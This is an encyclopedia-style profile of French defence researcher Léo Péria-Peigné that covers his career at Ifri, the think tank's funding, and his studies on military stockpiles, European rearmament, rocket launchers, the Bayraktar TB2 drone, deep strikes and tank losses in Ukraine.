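# Léo Péria-Peigné: career and work on armaments, drones and autonomous weapons

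## Career and position at Ifri

Léo Péria-Peigné is a French defence researcher at the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), a Paris think tank that Thierry de Montbrial founded in 1979. Since April 2026 he has headed its Defense Research Unit, a small team of civilian researchers and serving officers. He writes about how armies choose weapons, what the weapons cost, how many a country can build and how fast a war uses them up. His studies cover ammunition stocks, tanks, drones and rocket artillery, and the rearmament of Germany, Poland and Finland. He also discusses autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence, as one class of equipment among many.

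### From Sciences Po Lille to the Defense Research Unit

According to his page on Ifri's website, Léo Péria-Peigné has a master's degree in international relations and competitive intelligence from Sciences Po Lille, a public institute of political studies. Competitive intelligence is the lawful gathering and analysis of information about markets, rivals and technologies, usually for a company. He worked for two years in competitive intelligence and consulting in the arms sector, and also spent time at the Special Operations Command, which directs French special forces. He joined Ifri in early 2022.

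An older version of Ifri's *Léo Péria-Peigné*, online in May 2025, gives 2020 as the year of his degree. Neither that version nor the newer one gives the year he began his studies, his role at the Special Operations Command or the names of the firms he advised. His two years of consulting fill most of the time between a degree in 2020 and his start at Ifri in early 2022, so his time at the command probably overlapped with his studies or one of these jobs. The missing client names are the more interesting omission because he now assesses the industry that once employed him.

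At Ifri he joined the Observatory on Future Conflicts, a research programme that the French armed forces commission. His field there was "capability foresight", according to *Léo Péria-Peigné*, his contributor profile in Polytechnique Insights, the online magazine of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Capability foresight is the study of which weapons and forces an army will need, and how it will use them. In military usage, a capability is the ability to produce a given effect. Philippe Gros, a researcher at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS), another Paris think tank, told a parliamentary committee that its components include weapons and information systems, but also doctrine, organisation, the quality of the personnel and their training (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2023).

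He rose to become head of the Observatory, the position listed for him in Ifri's annual report, the *Rapport d’activité 2025*. In April 2026 he succeeded Amélie Férey as head of the Defense Research Unit. Férey had led the unit since 2021 and left to direct data projects and institutional relations at IRSEM, the defence ministry's strategic research institute, according to its *La Lettre* (2026). Vincent Tourret, who wrote a 2025 Ifri paper on the mass use of drones, now heads the Observatory.

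Férey's research concerns Israeli defence policy and the moral and legal justifications for targeted killing. Péria-Peigné, who succeeded Férey as head of the unit, specialises in military equipment and the companies that make it.

### How his subjects moved

Péria-Peigné's Ifri biography changed noticeably in a little over a year. In May 2025 it described him as a specialist in the defence industry and Turkish geopolitics who had also worked on conventional weapons in asymmetric conflicts (wars between a regular army and a much weaker opponent), "especially in Afghanistan". The current version, which mentions neither Turkey nor Afghanistan, describes him as a specialist in armaments and the defence industry who also works on the war in Ukraine and European rearmament. It highlights his writing on stockpiles, drones and Germany's *Zeitenwende* (the "turning point" in defence policy that Chancellor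 Olaf Scholz declared in 2022).

Péria-Peigné's publications had shifted well before Ifri rewrote his biography, and his page still lists Turkish forces among his research areas. His study of military stockpiles came out in December 2022, within a year of his arrival. A paper on the Turkish TB2 drone followed in April 2023, and his later country studies covered Germany (September 2023), Poland (February 2025) and Finland (April 2026). The selection of studies on his page includes none on Afghanistan, so that part of his work is hard to assess from it.

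Péria-Peigné joined Ifri at almost the same time as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. French officers and analysts had spent the previous twenty years thinking mainly about counter-terrorism. The war renewed interest in two ideas that are central to his later work. High-intensity war is sustained fighting between well-armed forces, with heavy losses of people and equipment. Attrition is the wearing down of forces through losses that they must replace, which makes arms production and stockpiles a military concern. Péria-Peigné was well placed to work on this subject because he had spent two years studying the arms business.

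His other recurring theme is the price of weapons. Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, observed that each generation of weapons costs far more than the last, so armies buy ever fewer. This is now called Augustine's law. In 2023 Péria-Peigné used it, under the name "Augustine paradox", to describe France to members of parliament. They were considering the military programming law (*loi de programmation militaire*, or LPM) for 2024 to 2030, which sets French defence spending and equipment targets for those years. The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) is the French state agency that buys and certifies weapons for the forces.

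*Géopolitique de l'armement* (Péria-Peigné, 2024), his one book for a general readership, examines weapons as political, technological and commercial objects from the Bronze Age to the age of drones, and covers the French case separately.

### The units he has worked in

Ifri does its defence work in its Security Studies Center, which Élie Tenenbaum directs. The center publishes in French and English for officials, companies and the general public, on subjects from terrorism and nuclear deterrence to the rebuilding of conventional forces. Its team includes both civilians and soldiers, which Ifri presents as one source of the center's credibility.

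Ifri's *Defense Research Unit* page describes a programme in which civilian researchers work with "military fellows" from the army, navy and air force on defence policy, the adaptation of armed forces and future conflicts. At the end of 2025 the fellows were an army colonel, a naval commander and an air force major, who remain serving officers while they write. They give the unit knowledge of operations that a purely civilian team would struggle to obtain, though they have career reasons to be careful about what they publish. An older Ifri description of the unit put French forces first and those of France's main allies second, and Péria-Peigné's country studies extend the work on allies.

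Ifri has described the Observatory on Future Conflicts as a multi-year framework contract that it ran with the FRS and Geo4i, a company that analyses satellite imagery, under the supervision of the army, navy and air force headquarters. Philippe Gros managed it for the FRS and Tenenbaum for Ifri. The partners undertook to give the forces an independent view of how conflict would develop up to 2035 and to recommend changes to the forces' capabilities. They also promised to hire junior researchers to train a new generation of strategists. Péria-Peigné fits that description, as he had finished his master's degree two years before he arrived. A newer Ifri text, *Observatory on Future Conflicts*, extends the horizon to 2040 and lists only Ifri and the FRS as partners.

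Neither description includes a price, but a related contract gives some sense of scale. BOAMP's *Avis d'attribution de marché* (2026), a notice in the French bulletin of public contracts, records the award of a separate "observatory of deterrence" to the FRS for 249,345 euros, after two bids. The contract lasts one year and renews twice. The official estimate of 250,000 euros covered all three years, or about 83,000 euros a year, which would probably pay for one researcher and little else. The Observatory on Future Conflicts serves three headquarters and may well cost more.

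### Who pays, and what a reader should make of it

Ifri as a whole is funded mainly by private money. In 2025, companies and other organisations supplied more than 70% of its resources, and the state added a subsidy. The number of partners grew from more than 70 in 2024 to over 90 in 2026, as European defence budgets also rose, but most partners have nothing to do with arms. Many are banks, energy groups or luxury houses.

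The arms industry is nonetheless well represented among Ifri's donors, which at the end of 2025 included Airbus, ArianeGroup, Arquus, MBDA, Naval Group, Nexter, Safran and Thales, as well as GICAT, the trade association for French land armaments. Two younger companies on the list, Helsing and Comand AI, sell artificial intelligence to armed forces. The SGDSN, the state body that coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, is also a donor. Ifri's list does not show how much each donor gives.

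Ifri's ethics charter, which the board adopted in December 2018, commits the institute to defending no particular interest and requires the board to rule on any funding whose size or origin could cast doubt on its independence. Ifri also has a three-member ethics committee, but all three members hold another position at the institute, one on the board, one as adviser to the president and one on the strategic council, so this is self-regulation. The charter also allows some work to stay confidential. Péria-Peigné spent four years on a programme for the military staffs, so he may have written studies that were not published.

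The relevance of these ties depends on the subject. When Péria-Peigné writes about tanks or missiles, some of the firms that stand to gain or lose from his conclusions give money to his employer, including the tank builder Nexter, the French half of KNDS, and the missile maker MBDA. When he wrote for the Observatory, the customers were the services whose equipment he was assessing. There is no sign that a donor or a headquarters ever altered a finding, and the donors compete with one another, which limits what any of them could usefully ask for. A more likely influence is the belief that Europe needs more weapons, on which industry, officers and defence researchers mostly agree. A study arguing for fewer would have few supporters among them. His recommendations to buy weapons deserve more scepticism than his figures on losses, stocks and orders, which can be compared with other counts.

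### Collaborators

Among his colleagues, Péria-Peigné has collaborated longest with Tenenbaum. Ifri published *Zeitenwende* (Tenenbaum and Péria-Peigné, 2023), a study of the state of the German armed forces, in partnership with the Observatory. In March 2025 the two contributed the European half of a double report on the transatlantic arms industry, and Jonathan Caverley and Ethan Kapstein wrote the American half.

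Péria-Peigné wrote Ifri's November 2024 study of deep precision strikes with Héloïse Fayet, who runs the institute's programme on deterrence and proliferation. The subject draws on her knowledge of missiles and nuclear doctrine and his knowledge of equipment. In February 2025 he wrote about Poland with Amélie Zima, a specialist in NATO and Polish defence policy. He also appeared with Gros, who coordinated the Observatory, before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 13 April 2023 to discuss new weapons. Gros surveyed the technologies, and Péria-Peigné then spoke about what France could afford.

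The *Léo Péria-Peigné* page of the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome lists him as a contributor to a publication on future military helicopters.

### Teaching and the press

According to Ifri, Péria-Peigné occasionally teaches at Sciences Po Lille, where he studied, and at Sciences Po Paris, but the institute does not specify courses or dates. He has no listed doctorate or university post. His reputation comes from his studies for Ifri and their use by officials and journalists.

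Ifri's researchers appear regularly in the French media. The institute counted more than 7,950 quotations and appearances in 2025, including over 840 on radio and television. *Le Monde* accounted for 67 of the total and the international broadcaster RFI for 138. Ifri breaks the figures down by outlet, not by researcher, so Péria-Peigné's share is unknown. Ifri staff also took part in more than twenty parliamentary hearings in 2025, on topics that included deep strikes and the Polish arms industry, but the annual report does not name the witnesses, so his part in them is also unknown.

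On 17 April 2025 Péria-Peigné took part in a public debate at Ifri with Nicolas Chamussy, the chief executive of KNDS, and Laura Kayali, defence correspondent of Politico Europe, on how the arms industry was coping with the return of war to Europe. In the summer of 2026 the self-described liberal-conservative French news site Atlantico ran a piece by him and Jérôme Pellistrandi, a retired general, on how Germany was building its own military-industrial complex, separate from France's. Atlantico's *Léo Péria-Peigné* page lists a second article, published between October 2025 and July 2026, about whether Ukraine's experience has upset Western estimates of necessary military spending.

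## Stockpiles, production and European rearmament

By the end of September 2022, France had delivered €233 million of military aid to Ukraine, which placed it eleventh among donors and twenty-second relative to the size of its economy. Poland, with a much smaller economy, had given more than €1.8 billion. In *Military Stockpiles*, Péria-Peigné (2022) took this gap as a reason to ask what equipment France should keep in storage and what other countries keep.

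### Old equipment in a long war

An army that loses tanks and guns faster than it receives them can build more or bring old ones out of storage. In 2022 Péria-Peigné largely ruled out building more, because factories need years and steady funding to expand, and the war may be over by then. Stored equipment is available sooner, even if it is out of date. It can return to combat or supply spare parts for machines still in service (cannibalisation). It can also go to an ally, or to reservists guarding sites at home, which leaves the best equipment for the front.

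Russia was his clearest example. After the losses of the Second World War, Soviet planners assumed that a vehicle in heavy combat would not last long. They built large numbers of similar models with interchangeable parts, and planned to replace damaged vehicles rather than repair them as Western armies would. Russia inherited tens of thousands of these vehicles and began drawing on them in April 2022. As a result, recently modernised T-72 tanks became rarer in the lists of Russian losses, and T-62s, a 1950s design, appeared by September. Russia then planned to refit 800 T-62s over three years.

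The number of vehicles in storage is a poor guide to how many can fight. Some Russian depots were open-air scrapyards, and badly paid staff sold parts on the black market. Some of the T-62s the army reactivated for exercises in 2018 needed more than a month of work. Western estimates of Russia's missile stocks, by contrast, were too low. In 2019 the Swedish Defence Research Agency put the stock of long-range land-attack missiles below 900, but by late 2022 Russia had fired more than 1,500.

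The United States stores equipment more carefully and makes money from it. More than 3,000 aircraft stand at an air base in the Arizona desert, where dry air slows corrosion. The air force sorts them into those it may fly again, those it keeps for parts and those it hopes to sell. In 2012 it recovered parts worth about $500 million. The United States also uses stored vehicles for diplomacy. Half of the 350 M113 armoured carriers that Western countries had given Ukraine came from American stocks.

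Western European armies had cut their reserves furthest, though not all to the same degree. Germany could still send Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft guns it had retired years before, and East German missiles. Britain had made similar cuts to France but gave far more military aid, about €3.7 billion by mid-October 2022 compared with France's €216 million in one table. Péria-Peigné attributes the difference partly to politics. British instructors had been training Ukrainian soldiers since 2015, and a planned reduction of the British army was about to free equipment anyway.

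### How France emptied its stores

Most French reserves disappeared between 2007 and 2016. A government savings programme, the general review of public policies, aimed to cut 54,000 of the defence ministry's 320,000 posts. Stored equipment was easy to cut because no current operation needed it. The forces moved to "just-in-time" supply, a method from Japanese car manufacturing in which parts arrive when they are needed and nobody pays to store a surplus. This works while demand is steady, which it is not in a major war.

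The air force closed its storage base at Châteaudun, which had held more than 500 airframes, and disposed of nearly all of them. About a hundred modernised AMX-10P infantry vehicles seem to have disappeared from the army's inventory. This left France with little equipment to spare when Ukraine asked for help. Its stock of CAESARs, which are truck-mounted 155 mm howitzers, fell from 76 to 58 by late 2022. At the usual availability rate of about 70%, roughly 41 of those would work on a given day, while French plans for a major war required 48.

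Péria-Peigné did not want France to copy Ukraine, because France has nuclear weapons, lies far from Russia, and might equally have to fight in the Middle East or defend an overseas territory. He recommended that the army hold much larger stocks of 155 mm shells, 120 mm mortar rounds and spare gun barrels, since barrels wear out quickly under heavy use. He also wanted it to keep some of the roughly 2,500 VAB armoured carriers it was replacing. He thought the air force needed more guided munitions and a central store for retired Mirage 2000D fighters. He suggested it could also hand ageing jets to the private companies that play the enemy in training, provided the companies maintained the aircraft and returned them in a crisis.

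His boldest proposal was for the navy. Old hulls are too expensive to preserve, so he suggested that a shipbuilder with an order for six ships build one or two more at its own expense. The navy would crew the extra ships until a foreign customer appeared, and could buy them in an emergency. France had tried this with the patrol boat *L'Adroit*, which joined the navy in 2012 and went to Argentina in 2018, after some trouble over returning it to its owner. The scheme leaves the builder with the risk of an unsold ship, and Péria-Peigné admits that the navy is already short of sailors.

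The study is strongest on vehicles and aircraft. Péria-Peigné largely set munitions aside as too complex and secret to examine in depth, yet his most urgent recommendation is for more ammunition. The war supports that recommendation well enough, but the study gives no figure for how many shells France should hold.

### From stocks to factories

The war lasted long enough for production to matter. Péria-Peigné had warned in 2022 that a high-intensity war could last more than a year, which was hard to reconcile with his dismissal of production. By the time he appeared before the National Assembly's defence committee on 20 November 2024, production was his main concern.

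Péria-Peigné testified alongside Benoit Rademacher, an armaments engineer who was then deputy director of IRSEM, and Julien Malizard, who held the chair in defence economics at the Institut des hautes études de défense nationale. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2024), Péria-Peigné says French arms makers survived after 1990 by producing slowly. If they had filled their shrunken orders quickly, with no exports to follow, the production lines would have closed and the skilled workers and suppliers would have gone. The slow pace also explains why customers had to wait so long for a CAESAR.

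The Leclerc tank shows the limits of that strategy. France planned to build more than 1,400 but cut the figure to about 400 after the Cold War. An export contract added another 400, but the production line closed in 2008, and fifteen years later most of the suppliers of spare parts had disappeared. The army had put some two hundred Leclercs into storage on delivery, and Péria-Peigné reported in 2022 that it had since stripped most of them. With the line closed, the reserve had become a source of parts. Germany kept its tank line open through exports, so it can wait longer than France for the tank the two countries plan to develop together.

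He also blamed peacetime rules. A 20 mm cartridge case, the metal cylinder that holds the propellant, takes six to eight weeks to make in France and less than two in Ukraine. He attributed the difference to the standards that the manufacturer KNDS must meet. Engineers also had to lower the headlights on the Griffon, a new armoured vehicle, to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. They redesigned the whole front, but the lights then struck the axles and broke.

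These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Péria-Peigné gave no batch sizes or failure rates for the cartridge cases, and a country under attack accepts risks with ammunition that a peacetime army can reasonably refuse. He told the committee that government orders were the main way to raise production. Much of the increase in French output came from delivering existing orders sooner, and companies feared investing in capacity that later contracts would not fill, a concern that faster certification would do little to address.

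This is why he disliked the phrase "war economy", which President Emmanuel Macron had used since June 2022 and which worried German and Polish partners. He preferred "return to normal", meaning that the industry would be able to produce faster, and perhaps more cheaply, after thirty years of just surviving. Malizard agreed that France did not have a war economy in the strict sense, as Ukraine did, with collapsing output and ordinary markets suspended. But he was less sure that the industry would return to normal, and on current budgets he expected it to keep its just-in-time model, except for some ammunition, missile and artillery lines. Output of the Mistral 3 air-defence missile had already quadrupled.

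Malizard saw the central problem as who should pay for spare capacity. A state-owned arsenal could have carried the cost, but a private company needs a credible promise of future orders. Péria-Peigné doubted that ownership explained much. The private German firm Rheinmetall expected to make more than a million shells in 2025, while France would struggle to reach 100,000. In shipbuilding, however, the partly state-owned Naval Group was doing far better than Germany's private yards. He suggested that European arms companies buy components and raw materials together, since each is too small a customer to get priority from suppliers. Malizard proposed a "stress test" like those central banks run, in which companies would say how long they would need to meet a sudden jump in orders.

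### The dispute over Poland

The sharpest disagreement at the Assemblée nationale was about the make-up of the French army. Péria-Peigné compared it to a bonsai because it had every kind of weapon but very few of each. He expected it to have 180 to 200 tanks and 110 artillery pieces under current plans, while Poland aimed for more than 2,500 tanks and 1,600 mobile guns. He granted that the army could grow, and that enlarging a capability is easier than recreating one. But France had been able to give Ukraine very little, which he thought had damaged French credibility in Europe. He also thought that adding new technologies only spread the money more thinly.

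Malizard said that imitating Poland would be counterproductive, and accused it of buying in a frenzy without enough thought about how it would use the equipment. He wanted gradual growth that French industry could absorb, with cheap civilian technology such as drones adding numbers. Rademacher objected to the comparison because France maintains the intelligence and command needed to enter a conflict first, and nuclear deterrence would take about 40% of its equipment spending, while Poland pays for neither. Péria-Peigné replied that allies might hear the emphasis on deterrence as an excuse for sending only a few brigades to help them.

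Some deputies also objected. Anne Le Hénanff found his remarks extremely severe, and the chairman, Jean-Michel Jacques, who had steered the military programming law through the Assembly, thought the term "bonsai" was often unfair.

Malizard had the stronger argument about Poland as a model. Péria-Peigné conceded that the Polish plan would run into serious personnel shortages, so its impressive totals were orders and ambitions more than usable forces. He was more persuasive when he argued that Poland's neighbours could see it preparing to defend them, while a 40% rise in the French budget was harder for outsiders to interpret. He exaggerated when he said that France would not gain a single extra gun, ship or aircraft, because he had just told the committee that France planned to enlarge its tiny fleet of rocket launchers.

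One of Malizard's figures supports Péria-Peigné's case. Citing Augustine's law of rising weapon costs, he estimated that a defence budget must rise by 20% every six years, for a generation, just to keep an army the same size.

Rademacher pointed out that article 49 of the programming law already obliged companies selling war equipment to build strategic reserves. Péria-Peigné had sought something similar in 2022, but he wanted more weapons and ammunition for the forces themselves. The DGA had also begun to sort its standards and consider exemptions before he testified, so that reform, which he welcomed, cannot have been a response to his testimony.

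### Germany's slow turn

Among the obstacles that Tenenbaum and Péria-Peigné found in Germany in 2023 were weapons out of service because of years of neglected maintenance, and a shortage of personnel, according to a later study of German defence (Ifri, 2026). Money was not the main obstacle, since Chancellor Scholz had announced a €100 billion fund. Tenenbaum and Péria-Peigné dated the start of the recovery earlier than Scholz's speech suggested, to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and Germany tentatively began to rebuild its forces.

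In November 2024 Péria-Peigné told the Assemblée nationale that the difficulties remained, citing an ageing population, too few people drawn to military careers and poor infrastructure. He also said that France was no longer Germany's first military partner and should seek other partners, including Poland. By February 2026 Ifri's emphasis had shifted to Germany's growing power and the consequences for France if Berlin built European defence around NATO and German industry.

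Péria-Peigné examines France's vulnerabilities in *Géopolitique de l'armement* (Le Cavalier Bleu), then discusses quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and military competition on the seabed and in space.

### Whose weapons Europe buys

*A Transatlantic Defense Industrial Base?* (Caverley, Kapstein and colleagues, 2025) gives two opposing answers to the question of where Europe should get its weapons. Caverley and Kapstein, the American contributors, argue that Europe cannot achieve "strategic autonomy", the ability to defend itself without depending on the United States. European countries feel the Russian threat unequally, so they want different weapons. Those closest to Russia need them at once and buy abroad, which leaves less money for European factories. Spending on factories in turn leaves less for research, where the gap with the United States is widest. The American government spent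 $144 billion on military research, development and testing in 2023, while EU states spent under €10 billion on research and development in 2021. Caverley and Kapstein conclude that Europe should accept the role of junior partner and specialise where American companies are weak, as Norway has done with its anti-ship missile.

Tenenbaum and Péria-Peigné answer that this picture is too gloomy. European companies make many advanced weapons, and American supplies come with delays, export controls and limits on use. They want a more equal partnership and reject the conditions that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright set for European defence in 1998, including that Europe should not duplicate what the United States already had.

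The evidence on purchases is less one-sided than the American essay suggests. Caverley and Kapstein report that 78% of EU arms imports in the year to June 2023 came from outside the Union. In a footnote they give another count, for European NATO members from February 2022 to September 2024, which includes weapons that countries bought at home. In that count, American suppliers account for 34% and other non-European suppliers for 14%, so about half the spending went to European suppliers. Their point about research is harder to answer, because more orders for today's weapons will not close the research gap.

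Rocket launchers are a good test of both positions because Europe had almost none of its own to sell. They are trucks or tracked vehicles that fire salvos of rockets or single guided missiles, and Ukraine used the American HIMARS to hit Russian depots and command posts well behind the front. *Multiple Launch Rocket Systems* (Péria-Peigné, 2026) reports that European armies had ordered 119 HIMARS, 74 Israeli PULS and 310 South Korean Chunmoo launchers by January 2026. Fast delivery mattered a great deal. Poland signed for 288 Chunmoos in late 2022 and received the first within about a year, while Latvia ordered six HIMARS in 2023 and expected them in 2027.

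The vehicle is the easiest part of a rocket launcher to build, but the suppliers of its ammunition and targeting software can control how it is used. The German branch of KNDS and the Israeli company Elbit wanted their joint launcher to fire a widely used American rocket, but the rocket's owner, Lockheed Martin, refused. Lockheed was backing a rival launcher with Rheinmetall. Washington had also restricted the targets that Ukraine could strike with American missiles, and Péria-Peigné warns that HIMARS software could impose similar limits on European users. These examples are the best evidence for his side of the transatlantic argument, although Caverley and Kapstein predicted the rush to buy abroad.

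France has only a few hundred rockets for its launchers, which a single battery could fire in a week or two. A battery of four launchers, each firing two salvos of six rockets a day, would use 1,440 a month. Only about four of France's old launchers were working in 2026, and spare parts may run out after 2027. According to Péria-Peigné, France plans to have 13 replacements by 2030 and 26 by 2035, fewer than the 32 he had mentioned to deputies. He puts the ideal fleet at 70. He criticises a French plan to buy the Indian Pinaka as a stopgap. Its longest-range rocket, still in development, would reach 120 km, short of the 150 km the army wants. Buying the Pinaka would also undercut France's appeals to other Europeans to buy European.

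The French government has moved in the direction he favours on launchers. In 2022 he called France's artillery extremely poor and urged a revival, and the programming law then funded new launchers and a French design with its own ammunition. According to Army Recognition, the DGA organised a competition between industrial teams, with test firings due in May 2026. Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026* reports two prototypes. ArianeGroup, an Ifri donor, is one of the companies involved. The war had made the need obvious, so his influence on the decision was probably small.

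Finland had far less to rebuild. Péria-Peigné's *Finland* (2026) describes a country that, according to Ifri's summary, has changed its strategic culture and military model perhaps less than any other in Europe since the Cold War. Finland designed its forces after the Second World War to deter another Soviet invasion and kept that purpose when others moved to missions abroad, so he treats it as an example for European rearmament. In 2025 Finland had 41 American-designed M270 launchers, while France had nine. But Finland shares a long border with Russia, and its model would be difficult to transfer to a country whose voters feel much safer.

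## Drones, tanks and long-range strike

Cheap drones have made it harder for countries to predict which of the weapons they stockpile will still be useful in ten years. Péria-Peigné addressed this problem in a briefing on a Turkish drone, a joint study of long-range strike and a study of tanks. In all three, he treats drones as an addition to older weapons and doubts that they will replace them. This position was easy to defend in 2023 but needed much more argument by 2025.

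### A modest drone with a famous name

The Bayraktar TB2 is a Turkish drone that can find and strike targets. It became famous in 2020, when Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and again in 2022 in Ukraine, when some observers called it a "miracle weapon". In *TB2 Bayraktar* (2023), Péria-Peigné examined how much of this reputation was deserved by comparing the drone's technical performance with its combat record since 2016 and interviewing people in the industry.

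The TB2's performance is ordinary. It carries less than 100 kg, cruises at 130 km/h and, without a satellite link, must stay within 150 km of its control station. Its low speed makes it vulnerable to air defences but also harder for radar to detect. Its advantages are a price below $5 million and a range of light guided munitions that the Turkish firm Roketsan makes for it. The price matters because a tactical drone in Ukraine lasts about ten sorties, so each TB2 flight costs as much as $500,000 in lost aircraft.

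Azerbaijan had only about twenty TB2s in 2020. They flew alongside Israeli Harops, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it, and radio-controlled civil aircraft that acted as decoys for Armenian air defences. The TB2s helped to destroy those defences and then attacked ground forces at less risk, so the success came from the combination. TB2s had also destroyed air-defence systems in Libya the year before, but the forces using them lost many drones in the air and on the ground.

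Ukraine probably never had more than twenty TB2s available at once. They did well in the first months, when Russia failed to coordinate its ground forces with its air defences, and they served as decoys in the attack that sank the cruiser *Moskva*. They became rarer after the summer of 2022, which suggests heavy losses. Péria-Peigné attributes the TB2 legend partly to observers who took every Ukrainian drone for a TB2, and partly to the Ukrainian government, which used the footage well. Stein (2021), in *Say Hello to Turkey’s Little Friend*, had reported before the invasion that Moscow did not consider the TB2 a threat to a high-end adversary, a view that proved correct only once Russia's air defences were in place.

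The briefing is as much about Turkish policy as about the aircraft. The United States imposed an arms embargo after Turkey occupied northern Cyprus in 1974, and Turkey responded by building its own arms industry. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government has strongly supported Baykar, which makes the TB2, even against Turkish rivals. Baykar's technical director, Selçuk Bayraktar, married one of Erdoğan's daughters in 2016. After the attempted coup that year, the government removed several officers who had criticised the reliability of the drone's control link.

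Turkey can offer the TB2 to other countries quickly and with fewer political conditions than Western weapons carry. About a dozen African states have bought it. Poland ordered 24 in May 2021, after a bad year in Turkey's relations with the European Union, and the United Arab Emirates bought 120 in 2022. Finland considered a purchase while Turkey was blocking its entry to NATO. Sales can also cause trouble. Turkey faced accusations of taking sides after Kyrgyzstan used Turkish drones in border clashes with Tajikistan.

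The evidence that drone sales increased Turkey's influence is weaker than the evidence on the drones' performance. The Emirati purchase came a year after Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had begun to reconcile, so it may have been a result of the reconciliation. Péria-Peigné also says that the TB2 quadrupled Turkey's profits from military aviation in Africa, but by his figures they grew to about three and a half times their earlier level, from $83 million in 2020 to $288 million in 2021. Stein rejects the theory that Turkey was selling drones to Poland and Ukraine in order to contain Russia.

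Péria-Peigné wanted France to prepare for the TB2's successors rather than copy the TB2, which he already considered dated in many respects, and to keep strike drones cheap enough to lose. The nearest French equivalent, Safran's Patroller, began as an unarmed observation drone because France refused to arm drones until 2017. He blamed the delay on the official specifications, not on the manufacturers, which included Safran, an Ifri donor.

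### Striking behind the front

*Deep Precision Strikes* (Fayet and Péria-Peigné, 2024) examines how attacks on command centres, ammunition depots, airfields and refineries behind the front were changing, and how France should respond. It draws on military history, public data on missiles, and interviews with officers, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers, some of them conducted in Kyiv in July 2024.

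NATO doctrine divides the ground behind the front by the size of the unit responsible for it. A brigade covers the first 50 km, a division up to 150 km and an army corps up to 300–500 km. A deep strike generally hits a target beyond the first 50 km. Armies developed the idea in the First World War, when neither side could break through the trenches, and the static front in Ukraine revived it. A strike can have effects well beyond the target it destroys. After Ukraine received rockets with a range of 80 km in 2022, Russia moved depots from 40 km to more than 80 km behind the front, which made supplying its troops harder.

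An attacker can get through air defences with a few fast, stealthy or agile missiles, or overwhelm them with many cheap weapons. Russia learned to do both at once by adding the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a one-way drone that flies at less than 200 km/h with a small warhead, to its missile salvos. The drones occupy the defenders and use up their ammunition, which gives the missiles a better chance of getting through. Early reports put the Shahed-136's price at $20,000, though the real figure may be up to ten times higher.

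Slow drones used on their own need a gap in the defences. Ukrainian experts described a "wall" of jamming and anti-aircraft weapons reaching about 50 km from the front. Beyond it the defences thin out, and even a small warhead can damage a refinery, though it will do little to a bunker. As defenders adapt, the drones need better components, which shrinks their price advantage, although Fayet and Péria-Peigné do not expect it to disappear.

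Few European countries could carry out such strikes without first winning control of the air. Most of their long-range missiles are launched from aircraft, and their ground forces have almost nothing with a range above 500 km. France has high-quality missiles but not many of them. It modernised between 200 and 300 air-launched SCALP cruise missiles and bought about 200 naval cruise missiles, then gave some of the SCALPs to Ukraine. Europe also has too few of the short-range air defences that Ukraine uses against drones.

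The study's best argument is about scarcity. France intended the SCALP for fairly wide use, but it has so few that political leaders usually decide whether to fire one. More advanced missiles could make this worse, since a hypersonic missile would cost $41 million by an American estimate. The older American ATACMS cost less than $2 million each because the manufacturer made 3,500 of them. Fayet and Péria-Peigné therefore want France to buy both advanced missiles and large numbers of cheap drones and decoys, but they do not say how many. They also want decoys that look like cruise missiles on radar and coordinate with the rest of the salvo, and it is hard to see how those would stay cheap.

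They would keep conventional ballistic missiles off France's nuclear-armed submarines to avoid escalation, since a country under attack may not know whether an incoming missile is nuclear. They also advise caution in choosing targets in a nuclear-armed state, because a strike on a headquarters or radar could damage the system that controls its nuclear weapons.

### Counting lost tanks

By mid-August 2025, the open-source site Oryx had recorded the loss of 4,084 Russian and 1,246 Ukrainian tanks. Many of the best-known videos of the war in Ukraine show a drone hitting a tank. Péria-Peigné (2025) asked in *Main Battle Tank* whether these losses meant that the tank was obsolete. He used public loss counts, a paper from the French cavalry school, and interviews with European and Ukrainian soldiers and civilians.

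Heavy losses alone do not prove that tanks are obsolete. Britain lost 4,400 tanks in four years of the Second World War, and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 destroyed more than 2,600 in 20 days, yet armies kept buying them. Russia and Ukraine both inherited the Soviet practice of putting tanks in nearly every front-line formation, so heavy fighting was bound to destroy many. In the first weeks of the invasion, Russian tanks also ran out of fuel or advanced too far ahead of their infantry, repair crews and air defences to be recovered.

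Videos are a poor sample of what happens to tanks because armies publish their successes. If forty drones fail and the next one sets the tank on fire, the public sees only the last attack. Drones also film their own attacks, so their successes are more likely to be on video than those of mines.

The clip also often starts too late to show what first disabled the tank. A mine may already have broken its track, or artillery may have damaged it, and the crew may have left. The drone then burns the empty vehicle so that nobody can tow it away. Péria-Peigné writes that in the first two years such drones were more "scavengers" than "hunters". The clip ends too early to show whether anyone repaired the tank. Most of his interviewees thought that a third to a half of damaged tanks were recovered and reused in some way, if only for parts, but he admits that the interviews produced no reliable data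 on this.

Oryx counts only tank losses that it can verify from images, so the real number could be higher. But it also counts damaged, abandoned and captured tanks, some of which return to service. WarSpotting, a stricter count, listed 3,559 Russian tanks as destroyed by the same date. A captured tank can appear in both armies' losses if its new owner uses it and it is then destroyed. Ukraine has reportedly recovered more than 500 abandoned Russian tanks and sent about half of them back to the front.

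These counts are good evidence of which tanks Russia was using. T-55s, which are even older than T-62s, first appeared among its losses about a year after the T-62s did, a sign that it was running short of newer tanks. The counts are much weaker evidence of how dangerous it is to use a tank, because nobody knows how many tanks went into action and came back. Fewer losses may mean better tactics or just fewer tanks. The study's summary attributes the fall in losses to new tactics and equipment, but the main text's explanation, that tanks were used less often and depots were emptying, is more convincing.

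The evidence is weakest on what destroyed each tank. In Ukrainian figures from 2014, artillery caused 45% of tank losses, infantry 17%, other tanks 15% and mines 13%. By 2025 observers were attributing half of all losses to drones. Péria-Peigné answers that drones were rarely responsible on their own, but both the 50% figure and his answer rest on interviews. He also puts duels between tanks at under 5% of losses in 2024, but the French paper he cites for this was published in February 2024 and covers the fighting in 2023.

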